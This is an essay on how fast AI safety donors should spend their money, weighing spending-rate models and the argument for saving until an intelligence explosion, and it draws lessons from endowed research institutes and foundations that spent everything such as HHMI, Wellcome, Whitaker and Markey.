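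Cook and Corlouer thought their model's largest weakness was its treatment of safety research that other people fund. If there is a lot of that research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, though some policy work aims to do so.

Several of the model's inputs went out of date almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer put the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published. They assumed that $4 billion was available for AI risk, and funders now expect to give nearly half that amount in 2026 alone. The median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was then 2040, and timelines have since shortened. The model also assumes that a funder's money grows smoothly in proportion to what the funder already has, but much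 of the new money has come from Anthropic's sudden rise. Shorter timelines and more money in the field both move the model's recommended spending rate towards the upper end of its range, though slower growth from here would lower it again.

### What money is worth after AGI

Michael Dickens reached much lower rates with a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In the model, a group of donors decides once per decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If they have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, everyone survives and the remaining money still does good; otherwise, everyone dies.

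If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, they should spend only 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI has not arrived.

An earlier version of Dickens's model gave no value to money left over after AGI. It recommended spending a much larger share each decade, and sometimes the whole fund at once. Dickens changed it because a model in which money can buy only safety research will recommend buying a lot of it. Cook and Corlouer's model also ignores leftover money, so it is closer to the earlier version. Much of the difference between 5% and 35% therefore comes from different assumptions about whether philanthropic money will still be useful after AGI.

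Dickens's model probably gives too low a spending rate for a fund that starts now. Its ten-year steps are too long for a median AI timeline of one or five years, and it assumes that money turns into research instantly, so donors in the model lose nothing by starting late.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the earlier model to estimate how much funders would gain from better forecasts. A funder who was nearly certain of a forecast with a median of 2039 did 40% better by changing the spending schedule after learning that a forecast with a median of 2027 was right. The gain in the reverse case was 20%. When the problem was hard, however, the largest gains came from correcting funders who were wrongly sure of short timelines.

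Shifts of less than ten percentage points in a funder's confidence made almost no difference to the spending rate, and neither did raising confidence in short timelines from 40% to 60%. A fund can therefore ignore most forecast updates. A yearly review should be enough, with an extra one after a change as large as November's.

### The case for saving until AI can do the research

All of these models reward spending before AGI. William MacAskill, who doubted in 2019 that the present was history's most influential time, now argues that large donors should keep most of their money for the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and progress becomes much faster. He set out the case on 30 July 2026 in a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson at Forethought, a research group. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence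 Explosion?* summarises their arguments:

- Donors who invest in AI could multiply their money 10 to 100 times, because markets do not seem to expect such fast progress.
- AGI is not a deadline after which money stops working.
- AI workers would remove the shortage of staff that makes organisations hard to expand.
- Actors who adapt faster than large institutions could find "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while.

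A donor with enough money could then direct huge numbers of AI researchers to work on pandemic defence, computer security or the inner workings of AI models.

MacAskill wants donors to keep giving. He thinks good opportunities today are worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that the argument might fail if giving well on a large scale requires years of real-world learning, which AI labour could not shorten.

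A draft by William MacAskill reportedly suggested that a large donor give about 5% of their present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Forethought's list of his articles does not include the draft. Carol N's reply for Manifund, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), says the figure should be 30–50%. Manifund distributes grants, so it would benefit if donors gave sooner.

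Even a fund that paid out 4.5% a year from January 2027 would spend almost 14% of its starting value by the end of 2029, nearly three times the figure in MacAskill's draft. Carol N's figure is equivalent to 10–17% of the starting value a year, within the range of Cook and Corlouer's results.

Some of the disagreement is about values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on the reply, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that by the time a donor spent the saved money, people would either be dead or have lost control, or be winning and have plenty of funding. In the same discussion, Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in quality. Steering towards one of the best could then matter more than preventing extinction, and how to do that might be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun. A donor who mainly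 wants to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to wait.

The returns are also far from assured. A hundredfold rise in Anthropic's shares from their offer price would value the company at about $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A tenfold rise is easier to imagine. If a donor expects one and sees an even chance that money will still matter afterwards, saving would do more good than giving now if each later dollar did more than a fifth as much good as a dollar today. That depends on how much other people give and what the money can buy.

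### Rival donors and the same shares

Carol N's main argument is that other donors who own AI shares will get rich too. If a donor's influence depends on their share of all giving, growth that everyone enjoys does not increase it. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion now could supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waited for the money to grow tenfold, the $10 billion would be about 1% of annual funding of a trillion dollars.

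Her figures are probably too high for AI safety. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion and considers it plausible that about 10% of that, or $40 billion, will be spent each year. If a tenth of that spending went to AI safety, it would add $4 billion a year to the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. An extra $1 billion would make up about 35% of AI safety funding today and about 15% after the new donors arrive. That share would still be 15% if everyone's investments then grew tenfold.

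By this measure, waiting more than halves the value of the gift, even before counting the risk that money becomes useless. The argument for spending sooner is weaker for causes that the new donors will neglect. Political advocacy may be one, since Anthropic has barred its Public Benefit Fund from using its shares to support it.

Before Anthropic went public, small donors heard a simpler version of this argument. Suppose a charity expects $2 million from other donors this year and $20 million next year. A $200,000 gift would increase its budget by 10% this year or by 1% next year. Giving now might also let the charity hire the managers it will need to use next year's $20 million well.

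Other people in the field urged employees of AI companies to sell most of the shares they meant to donate and give the money away immediately. AI shares are likely to do best if progress is fast, which is when a donor will most regret having waited. Opponents of AI regulation own the same shares, so the price of political influence may rise with the donor's wealth. The same people also warned against putting the proceeds in a donor-advised fund unless the donor was sure to give only to ordinary charities, because such a fund cannot support groups that lobby without limit.

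Waiting gives donors time to learn, but much of what they learn comes from trying things and seeing what works. A donor who waits for others to try things first is relying on them not to wait too.

### Cheaper AI labour later

If AI makes research much cheaper, each saved dollar will buy more of it. But every other funder's dollar will buy more too, which lowers the value of an extra unit of research. For example, if the price of research falls by 90% and total spending stays the same, funders will buy ten times as much research. The net effect on the value of a saved dollar depends on *h*, the measure of diminishing returns.

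| Diminishing returns (*h*) | Value of an extra dollar after the price falls |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | The same |
| 2 | A tenth as much |

Cheaper labour is therefore a reason to save only if *h* is below 1, and Cook and Corlouer's figures for research and influence suggest that returns to a single year's spending diminish quickly. MacAskill's point about staff is stronger than the point about price. A group that can find only five good researchers a year has little use for ten times its budget. If AI workers removed that limit, returns would diminish more slowly, and a large fund could do far more in one year than it can today.

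This would have to happen while people still direct the work. Carol N objects that waiting for much more capable AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. She would rather use more AI now, while people still have some control over it, since it can already do many tasks. A fund can follow both suggestions in part by paying today for the computing power and software that would let researchers use AI labour as it improves.

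### How long organisations take to grow

Money spent on AI labour may produce results within days, but an organisation takes years to find out what it does well and earn outsiders' trust. An institute that can sustain growth of 50% a year would need almost six years to go from a budget of $10 million to $100 million. A donor who wants $100 million institutes in 2030 should have started some of them already, and one who hasn't should start now.

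MacAskill favours spending now on whatever will help donors give well later, and this is where his view is closest to Carol N's. She replies that such spending is nearly the same as ordinary giving, because a grant to a promising group both pays for its work and prepares it to use more money.

In reply to a reader, Dickens also applied his model to labour, assuming a 20% yearly return on building up the workforce and a median AGI date of 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to spend all effort on building capacity until 2050. With AGI only a few years away, such investments have much less time to pay off, so a grant that trains managers for an existing team makes more sense than one that encourages students to start a doctorate.

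### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers also have to decide where the money goes. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who handled over $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, has estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 comes to $31–62 million for each of them. Another $4 billion a year from new donors would raise that to roughly $100–200 million each.

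This limits how fast a new fund can spend well, and overspending might attract people who care more about the money than the work. But a lack of people has limited spending more than a lack of projects. While Coefficient's technical team tripled, its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million a year, and Hazell saw no clear fall in the good done per dollar.

A shortage of grantmakers is a poor reason to delay spending, because the shortage will get worse when the new money arrives. Carol N doubts that a donor can go smoothly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones, and thinks donors need practice. A fund that gives at a moderate rate in 2027 will have staff and a record of what worked by the time other donors need both.

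### A $500 million fund from January 2027

Suppose a donor sets up a grantmaking fund with $500 million in January 2027, and its investments earn a steady 5% a year after inflation. The fund pays out at the end of each year. It could pay 4.5% of its value each time, as a perpetual fund might, or 15% of its value, or it could spend everything in ten equal payments under the annuity rule.

| | 4.5% a year | 15% a year | Ten-year annuity |
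|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | $22.5M | $75M | $64.8M |
| Spent after 2 years | $45M | $143M | $130M |
| Left after 2 years | $505M | $405M | $419M |
| Spent after 5 years | $114M | $307M | $324M |
| Left after 5 years | $513M | $295M | $280M |
| Spent after 10 years | $230M | $489M | $648M |
| Left after 10 years | $526M | $174M | $0 |

If AGI arrived at the end of 2028 and made money useless, the first fund would have spent $45 million and wasted $505 million. The other two would each have spent about three times as much but still wasted more than $400 million. The next table shows the average amount each fund would spend before AGI, assuming a constant hazard rate.

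| Median wait for AGI | 4.5% a year | 15% a year | Ten-year annuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $23M | $68M | $65M |
| 4 years | $122M | $259M | $282M |
| 10 years | $337M | $437M | $451M |

None of the three is fast enough when the median is one year away. A funder who fully accepted the AI Futures Project's forecast, and thought money would be useless afterwards, would try to spend a large part of the fund during 2027.

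For a funder who is less sure, 15% seems the best of the three. It pays out the most in the first two years and still leaves $174 million if AGI takes longer than a decade. The annuity spends more in total, but with a four-year median there is an 18% chance that AGI will not have arrived when the money runs out. The funder could start closer to 20% if the first year's grants go well, and lower the rate in 2029 if progress has slowed.

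The field could absorb the first payment of $75 million, which is about 4% of what funders expect to give in 2026. Two investigators working at Coefficient's 2025 pace could handle it. Paying some multi-year grants in full at the start would protect the recipients if the fund later lost money or changed its plans.

An institute that spent the same endowment on its own research could not start at that level, because it would first have to hire people. If it spent $20 million in the first year and increased its spending by 50% a year, it would spend only $50 million in the first two years but $264 million in the first five, leaving $357 million. In the first two years, it could pay other groups to do work its own staff are not yet ready for.

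## Research institutes that live on endowments

Several research organisations have funded much of their work from investments for generations, so their accounts can be used to check the formulas. The Carnegie Institution for Science, separate from Andrew Carnegie's peace endowment, runs observatories and laboratories. The Russell Sage Foundation in New York conducts and funds social science research. The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton supports theoretical research, mostly in mathematics, physics and the humanities. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in the United States and the Wellcome Trust in Britain fund biomedical research on a much larger scale.

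The table uses financial years ending in 2025, except for Russell Sage, whose assets and grants come from a 2024 tax return summarised in Grantable's *Russell Sage Foundation*. The figure for its founding gift comes from Altss' *Russell Sage Foundation*.

| Institution | Founded | Endowment now | Yearly spending | Share paid by the endowment | Worst recent episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | 1902, with $10M from Andrew Carnegie | $889M | $143M, or $106M without a one-off cost | 37%, or 50% without that cost | A −7.9% return in 2022; $36.5M to leave an unused building in 2025 |
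| Russell Sage | 1907, with $10M from Margaret Olivia Sage | $467M (all assets) | $7.3M in grants, plus its own research | No figure | No figure |
| IAS | 1930, by Louis Bamberger and Caroline Bamberger Fuld | $1.26B | $93M | 67% | Eight small funds at less than half their original value in 2025 |
| Wellcome | 1936, with Henry Wellcome's drug company | £35.7B after liabilities | £1.9B | 100% | Lowest return since 2008 in 2022–23 |
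| HHMI | 1953, by Howard Hughes | $27.6B (net assets) | $1.05B | About 96% | Down to $14.0B in August 2009, after the crash |

### How much the endowments cover

Only Wellcome and HHMI come close to funding themselves entirely from their investments. Wellcome's *Annual Financial Report* calls the portfolio Wellcome's "sole source of funds". HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) report that it generally does not accept donations and that its income from inventions and other sources was just $38 million.

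An institute that pays out 4.5% of its endowment a year needs $22 of endowment for every dollar of annual spending to cover its whole budget. HHMI holds about $26 for every dollar it spends in a year, and Wellcome about £19 for every pound. IAS holds less than $14 and Carnegie about $8.

The Institute for Advanced Study has over a billion dollars and a 95-year history, but it still relied on gifts to keep its endowment growing faster than consumer prices in the year to June 2025. According to its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants*, it budgeted to spend 4.84% of its investments that year but spent 5.12%. The endowment earned about 7.4%. Without new gifts it would have grown by 2.2%, slightly less than consumer prices, but donors added $46 million and it grew by 6%. Four donors supplied 31% of the year's contributions.

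Carnegie relies more on grants. Carnegie Science's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026) show $53.3 million from the endowment, $22.1 million from grants and contracts and $4.7 million from gifts. According to the statements, Carnegie signed a 15-year lease on office space in Pasadena in September 2024, then changed its priorities, cut the lease to three years and decided not to move in. This cost $36.5 million, more than two-thirds of what it drew from the endowment that year. The loss came out of funds without donor restrictions, and Carnegie's undesignated reserves fell from $196 million to $149 million.

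Carnegie Science's spending rule reduces the effect of a bad market year on its budget. The rule bases 70% of each year's payout on the previous year's budget and 30% on the endowment's current value, as Carnegie's *Stewardship of a Legacy* explains. Its *Carnegie Year Book 2022 Financials* (2023) reports a return of −7.9% in fiscal 2022. A fund that loses 7.9% and also pays out 5% shrinks by about 13%, but Carnegie's rule would cut the next payout by only about 4%, before adding inflation.

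These portfolios suit institutions that expect to exist for centuries. In June 2025 about $600 million of IAS's investments, nearly half, was in funds that restricted withdrawals, and $98 million of that was locked up until fiscal 2031 or later. IAS had also promised such funds another $123 million when their managers asked for it. It still had enough cash to cover two years of costs, which is plenty for an institute with a steady budget. An AI safety fund whose deed requires it to spend a third of its capital in the year after a trigger could not invest this way.

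### Long appointments without grant applications

HHMI's best-known use of its endowment is to employ scientists for long periods. Its investigators stay at their own universities, but HHMI is their employer and pays the universities for laboratory space. An appointment currently lasts seven years, and HHMI can renew it any number of times. If HHMI does not renew it, the investigator gets two more years of support while the laboratory winds down. HHMI chooses people rather than projects, so investigators can change direction without applying for a new grant.

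It can make such promises because it already holds the money. Nine years of spending at the present level would total about $9.4 billion, a third of its net assets. AI safety groups cannot safely promise anyone a job for nine years, because their recent grants run for one to three.

The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) offers security to a small permanent faculty and gives about 200 fellowships a year to visitors from other institutions. The fellowships spread the benefit of the endowment among many people, though most of them have to find their next position elsewhere.

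An endowed institution does not have to give long grants. The Russell Sage Foundation made 171 grants in 2024, averaging $43,000 each and totaling only 1.6% of its assets. Its *Audited Financial Statements* page describes it as a private operating foundation, the legal form for foundations that mainly do their own work.

### The 3.5% rule for medical research

HHMI is a *medical research organisation*, a category of US charity not subject to the 5% payout rule for private foundations. According to its *2011 Annual Report*, HHMI must spend at least 3.5% of its endowment each year on direct medical research and related overheads. Grants to other organisations and investment management costs do not count.

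Grants do not count toward the 3.5%, which helps explain why HHMI employs its investigators. When it pays a scientist's salary and runs the laboratory itself, it can count the cost, but it could not count a $1 million grant to a university for the same laboratory.

With net assets of $27.6 billion, HHMI would spend about $970 million a year at 3.5% and $1.38 billion at 5%. It spent $847 million on medical research in the year to August 2025, or 3.3% of its net assets at the start of the year. Including all its general and administrative costs raises this to 3.8%, so HHMI probably spends only a little more than the law requires.

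The lower rate makes it much easier for a fund to last forever. With the 6% return and 15% volatility used earlier, a fund paying out 3.5% could keep funding the same amount of research even if costs rose 1.4 percentage points a year faster than prices. At 5%, the fund would slowly shrink even if costs rose only as fast as prices.

But a low minimum also lets a board accumulate money. HHMI's endowment was about $14.0 billion in August 2009, according to its *Finance & Investments*, and $16.1 billion two years later. In fiscal 2011 it disbursed $905 million, about 5.6% of the endowment. Consumer prices have risen by a little over 40% since then. After adjusting for that, HHMI's assets have grown by about a fifth and its spending has fallen by about a fifth. The older and newer totals are defined slightly differently, but the gap is too large for the definitions to explain much of it. This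 fits Hansmann's suspicion that trustees focus on the size of the fund, though HHMI may also have been cautious after the crash.

An AI safety institute cannot use the 3.5% rule, which applies only to medical research. The nearest alternative is an operating foundation, whose legally required spending on its own work never exceeds about 4.25% of its investments.

### How Wellcome stopped depending on one company

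Henry Wellcome made his fortune in pharmaceuticals, and his will set up the Wellcome Trust in 1936. According to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust*, the trust first relied on dividends from his company, which it eventually sold.

While the trust held the company, every grant depended on how well one firm's medicines sold. If the company cut its dividend by half, the trust lost half its income, even if the firm was investing the money sensibly. Selling the shares let the trustees spread the money across many assets and withdraw what their spending plan required, instead of what one board chose to distribute. They gave up control of the founder's firm and any later gains in its shares. As the earlier calculations for AI shares showed, a fund can afford to give up some expected return for a large reduction in volatility.

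Civil Society's *Wellcome's investments rebound to £37.6bn after £1bn drop* (2025) reports that in 2022–23 Wellcome's investments had their lowest return since 2008, but fell in value by less than 3%.

Wellcome says it spent £1,916 million in 2024/25, the third year of a plan to spend £16 billion in ten years. It spent about £5.2 billion in the first three years, which leaves an average of a little over £1.5 billion for each of the other seven. A ten-year total allows Wellcome to spend more in some years without permanently raising its budget. Outsiders can also judge the trustees more easily against a fixed total than against a yearly percentage, because a percentage target falls whenever the market does.

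The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are now in roughly the position Wellcome was in before it sold its shares in the company that funded it. Wellcome's success shows that a foundation can continue after its ties to such a company end, but not how quickly these two should sell.

### The Nobel Foundation's lost decades

Alfred Nobel left most of his estate, more than SEK 31 million, to a fund for prizes, to be invested in "safe securities". The Nobel Foundation's *Financial Management* explains that under the 1901 investment rules, this meant high-quality bonds, or loans backed by such bonds or by mortgages. These were safe in that the borrower would probably repay, but the repayments were fixed in kronor, so they lost value whenever prices rose.

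The Nobel Foundation's *Prize Amount and Market Value of Invested Capital* (2026) gives the value of the first Nobel Prize, SEK 150,782, as SEK 10.8 million in 2025 money. By 1907 the prize had fallen by 8% in kronor while prices had risen by 12%, so it had already lost 18% of its real value.

Inflation and taxes both reduced the real value of the Nobel Prize. Suppose a fund holds only bonds and spends all the interest, while prices rise by 2% a year. After 50 years its budget buys 37% of what it bought at the start. A new 25% tax on the interest would then lower that to 28%. Sweden exempted the Nobel Foundation from tax in 1946, and in the 1950s the foundation changed its investment policy with the government's backing, according to FA Magazine's *Nobel Prize Seeks Hedge Fund Boost After Awards Sink 20%*. It could then buy property and most kinds of shares. The prize did not regain its original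 real value until 1991.

In 2012 the Nobel Foundation cut the prize by 20%, from SEK 10 million to SEK 8 million, and looked for savings on its banquet. The cut returned the prize to roughly its 1901 value after inflation. Nobel's bequest was worth about SEK 1.7 billion in 2012 money, and the same conversion puts the original prize at about SEK 8.1 million.

The fund was in fairly good condition when the board cut the prize. Its invested capital was SEK 3,075 million at the end of 2012, about 1.8 times the original bequest after inflation, and it returned 7.9% that year (Nobel Foundation, 2013). The foundation pays for five prizes (Sweden's central bank pays for the one in economics), so the cut saved SEK 10 million a year, or about 0.3% of its capital. Reducing spending while a fund is still large is easier for a prize than for an institute that would have to dismiss staff. The full prize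 for 2025 was SEK 11.0 million, according to the Nobel Foundation, about 2% more than the first prize after inflation.

The earlier losses are the more useful warning. Nobel's phrase was reasonable in 1895, but the rules based on it did harm for half a century, and changing them required the government's support. An AI safety donor should avoid listing permitted investments in the deed, because a requirement to hold AI shares, or a ban on them, could become just as harmful.

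### Why survivors are a poor guide

All five institutes, and the Nobel Foundation, still exist. Their survival is weak evidence of whether a new endowment would last, because anyone looking for examples today will find the ones that lasted. If a hundred endowed institutes had started in 1905 and 1% of the remaining ones had closed each year, about 30 would be left, and a survey of existing institutes would miss the 70 or so that had closed.

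The sample is favourable in other ways too. The five are famous partly because their scientists did well. They began with large gifts and invested mainly from the United States and Britain, where no government seized investors' property during the period.

An endowment can also survive while losing much of its capacity to fund research. Russell Sage's first $10 million would be worth about $335 million today if it had only kept up with consumer prices. The foundation has more than that, $467 million, even if later gifts account for some of it. But if researchers' pay rose 1.5 percentage points a year faster than prices, $467 million would pay for only about a quarter as many researchers as $10 million did in 1907.

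### Hughes investigators compared with other scientists

A fairer test compares similar scientists under different funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with scientists who had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerated early failure and gave its investigators freedom to experiment. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and aims fixed in advance, and the money stopped if the grant wasn't renewed.

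The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers looked most like the investigators', then compared how each group's output changed. If investigators went from four papers a year to seven while similar prizewinners went from four to five, the method would attribute two of the investigators' three extra papers to the appointment.

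Appointment as an HHMI investigator was associated with 39% more publications overall and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse, after adjusting for the papers' age, than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, and they moved into new topics more often. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers is easier to explain if security led investigators to take larger risks than if HHMI had simply picked better scientists.

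Selection could still account for part of the result. HHMI's reviewers read applications and talked to colleagues, so they may have spotted people who were about to do something important before it showed in their publication records. An HHMI appointment also brings more money and prestige, which attract good students and perhaps extra citations, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer terms. The subjects were also already among the best biologists of the 1990s. A young AI safety researcher with no record to protect might respond quite differently to seven years of freedom.

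### Long funding without an endowment

Even if long appointments caused the whole gain, that would not show that endowments did, because the investigators responded to the terms of their appointments, and NIH could have offered the same terms with money from Congress. HHMI's endowment mattered because it made the promise of those terms believable.

A donor can make the same promise with much less capital. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and the fund earns a steady 4% after inflation, funding seven years and a two-year wind-down takes about $7.4 million. Funding the same post indefinitely at a 4.5% payout takes $22 million. A donor with $100 million could therefore offer HHMI's terms once to 13 researchers, or fund four permanent posts. The 13 researchers would need new funding in the tenth year, but the money for their first nine years would be safe if an independent body held it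 in low-risk assets.

Seven years may also be too long. If the median forecast for AGI is four years away and the hazard rate is constant, a seven-year appointment has a 30% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. A four-year appointment with a one-year wind-down would cost about $4.5 million, so $100 million would cover 22 people. They would have less time to recover from an early failure, and having that time was probably part of why the HHMI appointments worked. But four years is still longer than the grants most AI safety researchers now depend on.

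## Funds that spent everything, and a funder that left its field

Unlike the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a spend-down fund can support people only until it closes, after which they need another funder. Four American foundations that closed on purpose between 1996 and 2006 show who can take over.

| Fund | Closed | Yearly spending | What it left | Main payers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
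| Whitaker Foundation | 2006 | About 5% of assets until 1991, then up to $70M | Biomedical engineering departments | Universities and the US government |
| Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust | 1997 | About 9% of the money it received | Established scientists and some training programmes | The US government and host institutions |
| Aaron Diamond Foundation | 1996 | About 15% of its 1986 assets | An AIDS research centre | The US government, charities and other foundations |
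| John M. Olin Foundation | 2005 | No figure | Centres at leading law schools | Universities |

### Whitaker and biomedical engineering

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who made his fortune in electrical connectors, died in 1975. He and his wife left $131 million to a foundation with no clearer purpose than to improve people's lives. Its leaders chose biomedical engineering, which produces devices such as artificial joints and medical scanners, because almost nobody else would pay for it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence* explains that NIH regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering in them because it thought the National Science Foundation should fund them, while the National Science Foundation thought engineering proposals with a lot of medicine in them belonged at NIH.

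Whitaker hated bureaucracy and did not want his name on an institution that might drift from his wishes. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006), he suggested that the foundation spend everything within 40 years of his death, or by 2015. In 1991 its governing committee chose 2006 instead. The foundation had been giving away about 5% of its assets a year, and the committee thought that was too little to establish a field.

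Bloom (2005) reported in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* that yearly spending then rose to as much as $70 million. Under the annuity formula given earlier, a fund with 15 payments left and a 5% real return can start by spending 9.6% of its capital, almost twice Whitaker's previous rate.

The foundation used its last 15 years to find successors. It told other funders and universities about the closing date years in advance, and it asked universities to match its grants or come close. Boston University added $18 million to a $14 million grant (B.U. Bridge, *$14M Whitaker Foundation award*, 2001), and the University of Pennsylvania added $42.8 million to a grant of the same size (Penn Today, *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education*). Together they promised more than $2 for every dollar from Whitaker. They would probably have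 spent some of that on engineering anyway, but a university that has hired professors and put up a building will find it hard to abandon them.

To protect the money it had promised, Whitaker also moved its investments into corporate bonds and then US Treasury bonds as its closure approached, because its president worried that the stock market was too volatile to support large programmes. It announced its last round of grants, worth $10 million, in 2003 and spent the next three years managing existing ones. Closing a private foundation can in principle trigger a tax as large as its remaining fund. The IRS confirmed in 2002 that a foundation with no assets left owes no such tax and need not keep monitoring old grants.

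The United States had 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and about 80 when the Philanthropy Roundtable counted them after the Whitaker Foundation had closed. Whitaker helped create 30 departments, so roughly half of the growth happened at universities where it had done less or nothing. One professor of bioengineering told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the field would have developed without Whitaker but would have taken another 20 years. This is an admirer's guess, and advances in molecular biology and microelectronics were also drawing engineers into medicine during that period.

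The government became the field's largest new funder. NIH gained an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering in 2000. The institute expected to make $270 million in grants in 2006, nearly four times what the Whitaker Foundation gave in its biggest years. The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute also made grants in the field.

The field survived the foundation's closing, but these funders did not fully replace it. Whitaker had been the most willing to support young researchers who had too few results to compete for NIH money. One of them told Bloom that NIH would almost certainly have refused his project at the start, but that he now had results to show the agency. As the foundation closed, the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* reported fears of a "gaping financial hole". Some researchers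 also worried that Whitaker had trained more bioengineers than the field could employ.

### The Markey Trust and its evaluators

Lucille Markey inherited a fortune from baking powder and Texas oil. Her will gave her trust 15 years to spend everything on basic medical research. The National Research Council's *Funding Biomedical Research Programs* (2006) lists her reasons. She wanted the money to have its effect quickly, under trustees she knew, and to pay for grants instead of a permanent staff. She also thought any foundation's goals could become obsolete.

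She died in 1982, and the trust operated from January 1984 to June 1997. It gave away $507 million. The yearly average of about $38 million was a little over 9% of the roughly $400 million it received, not counting investment income. Administration took about 5% of the total, compared with 8% at similar foundations.

The trust's spending was very uneven. A legal dispute over natural gas prices stopped most new grants for two years, but the trust kept its closing date. In fiscal 1988 it then awarded $105 million for research programmes, about a third of all it ever gave for them. The average award fell from $7.6 million in 1986 to $1.2 million in 1995, as the trustees moved from building new centres to supporting individual researchers. This order was sensible because a new centre needs years to recruit staff. About 30% of these grantees asked for extra time, some for as long as four years.

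The trustees mostly paid one-time costs, such as equipment and setting up a new professor's laboratory. The host institution had to cover the running costs. Grantees knew from the start that the trust would not renew their awards.

Near the end, the trust paid the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to evaluate how well it had spent its money and what other funders could learn. The National Research Council's evaluation of the research programme grants drew on 19 site visits, 12 telephone interviews, progress reports and the trust's archives. Nearly all of the 92 recipients had spent the money as proposed, but the evaluation committee could not judge the grants' scientific quality or effect because the trust had asked for so little reporting that the necessary data did not exist. Scientists liked this freedom, and it may have helped their work, although this can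 no longer be shown.

The National Academies' *Bridging the Bed-Bench Gap* examined Markey grants for training scientists to connect laboratory research with medicine. Five of the nine programmes the committee studied most closely were still running after their five years of Markey money ended. Washington University in St. Louis kept its programme going with its own funds, Columbia with endowment money, and Johns Hopkins with NIH support. The committee did not choose the nine at random, so the survival rate for all the programmes may differ. It advised other funders to offer longer support or to involve later funders from the start.

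The trust also supported 113 young scientists, the Markey Scholars, for up to about seven years each. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Lucille P. Markey Trust Programs in the Biological Sciences* compares them with applicants the trust turned down. All the scholars who stayed in academia had won tenure, compared with 63% of the highest-ranked unsuccessful applicants. The scholars also won more of NIH's standard research grants. They may have done better because the trust chose the best people, although comparing them with highly ranked applicants reduces that problem. Either way, the government was paying for much of the scholars' later work.

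In 2006, nine years after the Markey trust closed, the National Research Council thought that no other funder of biomedical research had "filled the void". NIH was spending far more than Markey ever had, so the council presumably meant a lack of large grants with few conditions. NIH did not start a small programme for risky research until 2004.

### The Aaron Diamond Foundation and its research centre

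Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, and his wife, Irene, gave their foundation ten years to spend its money. According to *The Aaron Diamond Foundation* (Nash, 2006), they agreed on the deadline in early 1984, while planning to support medical research, minority education and culture in New York. They thought they could make a difference in those areas if they spent heavily for a short time. They made AIDS a priority only later, although Noozhawk, a Californian news site, describes Irene Diamond as driven by the urgency of the epidemic.

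Aaron Diamond died a few weeks later. Other board members told Vincent McGee, who later became the foundation's director, that they did not intend to respect the ten-year limit. Irene Diamond spent nearly $20 million of her own money on legal fees and settlements to remove those members. A new board then set 31 December 1996 as the closing date. The couple's lawyer had recorded their wishes in a letter alongside the will. A deadline in the foundation's governing documents would probably have been harder to ignore.

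The Aaron Diamond Foundation had $150 million when it began to look for grantees in 1986, according to Center for Strategic Philanthropy and Civil Society's *Aaron Diamond Foundation (1955–1996)*. It made $3.1 million of grants that year and $8.9 million the next, or 2% and 6% of its 1986 assets. By the end of 1996 it had spent $220 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Aaron Diamond Foundation Unmasks HIV's Weak Spots*. That is an average of about 15% of its 1986 assets a year, so the later payments must have been much larger.

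The foundation's early medical grants covered AIDS, cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. An adviser, Alfred Gellhorn, persuaded the board to concentrate on AIDS because other donors and the government already spent heavily on cancer and heart disease. In October 1987 New York's health commissioner asked the foundation to lead a group of donors in creating an AIDS laboratory. He had spent almost a year looking for someone to do it. The city could offer 20 years of rent-free space and $3.4 million for renovations. He estimated the remaining cost at $5–6 million over the first three or four years, about 4% of the foundation's 1986 assets.

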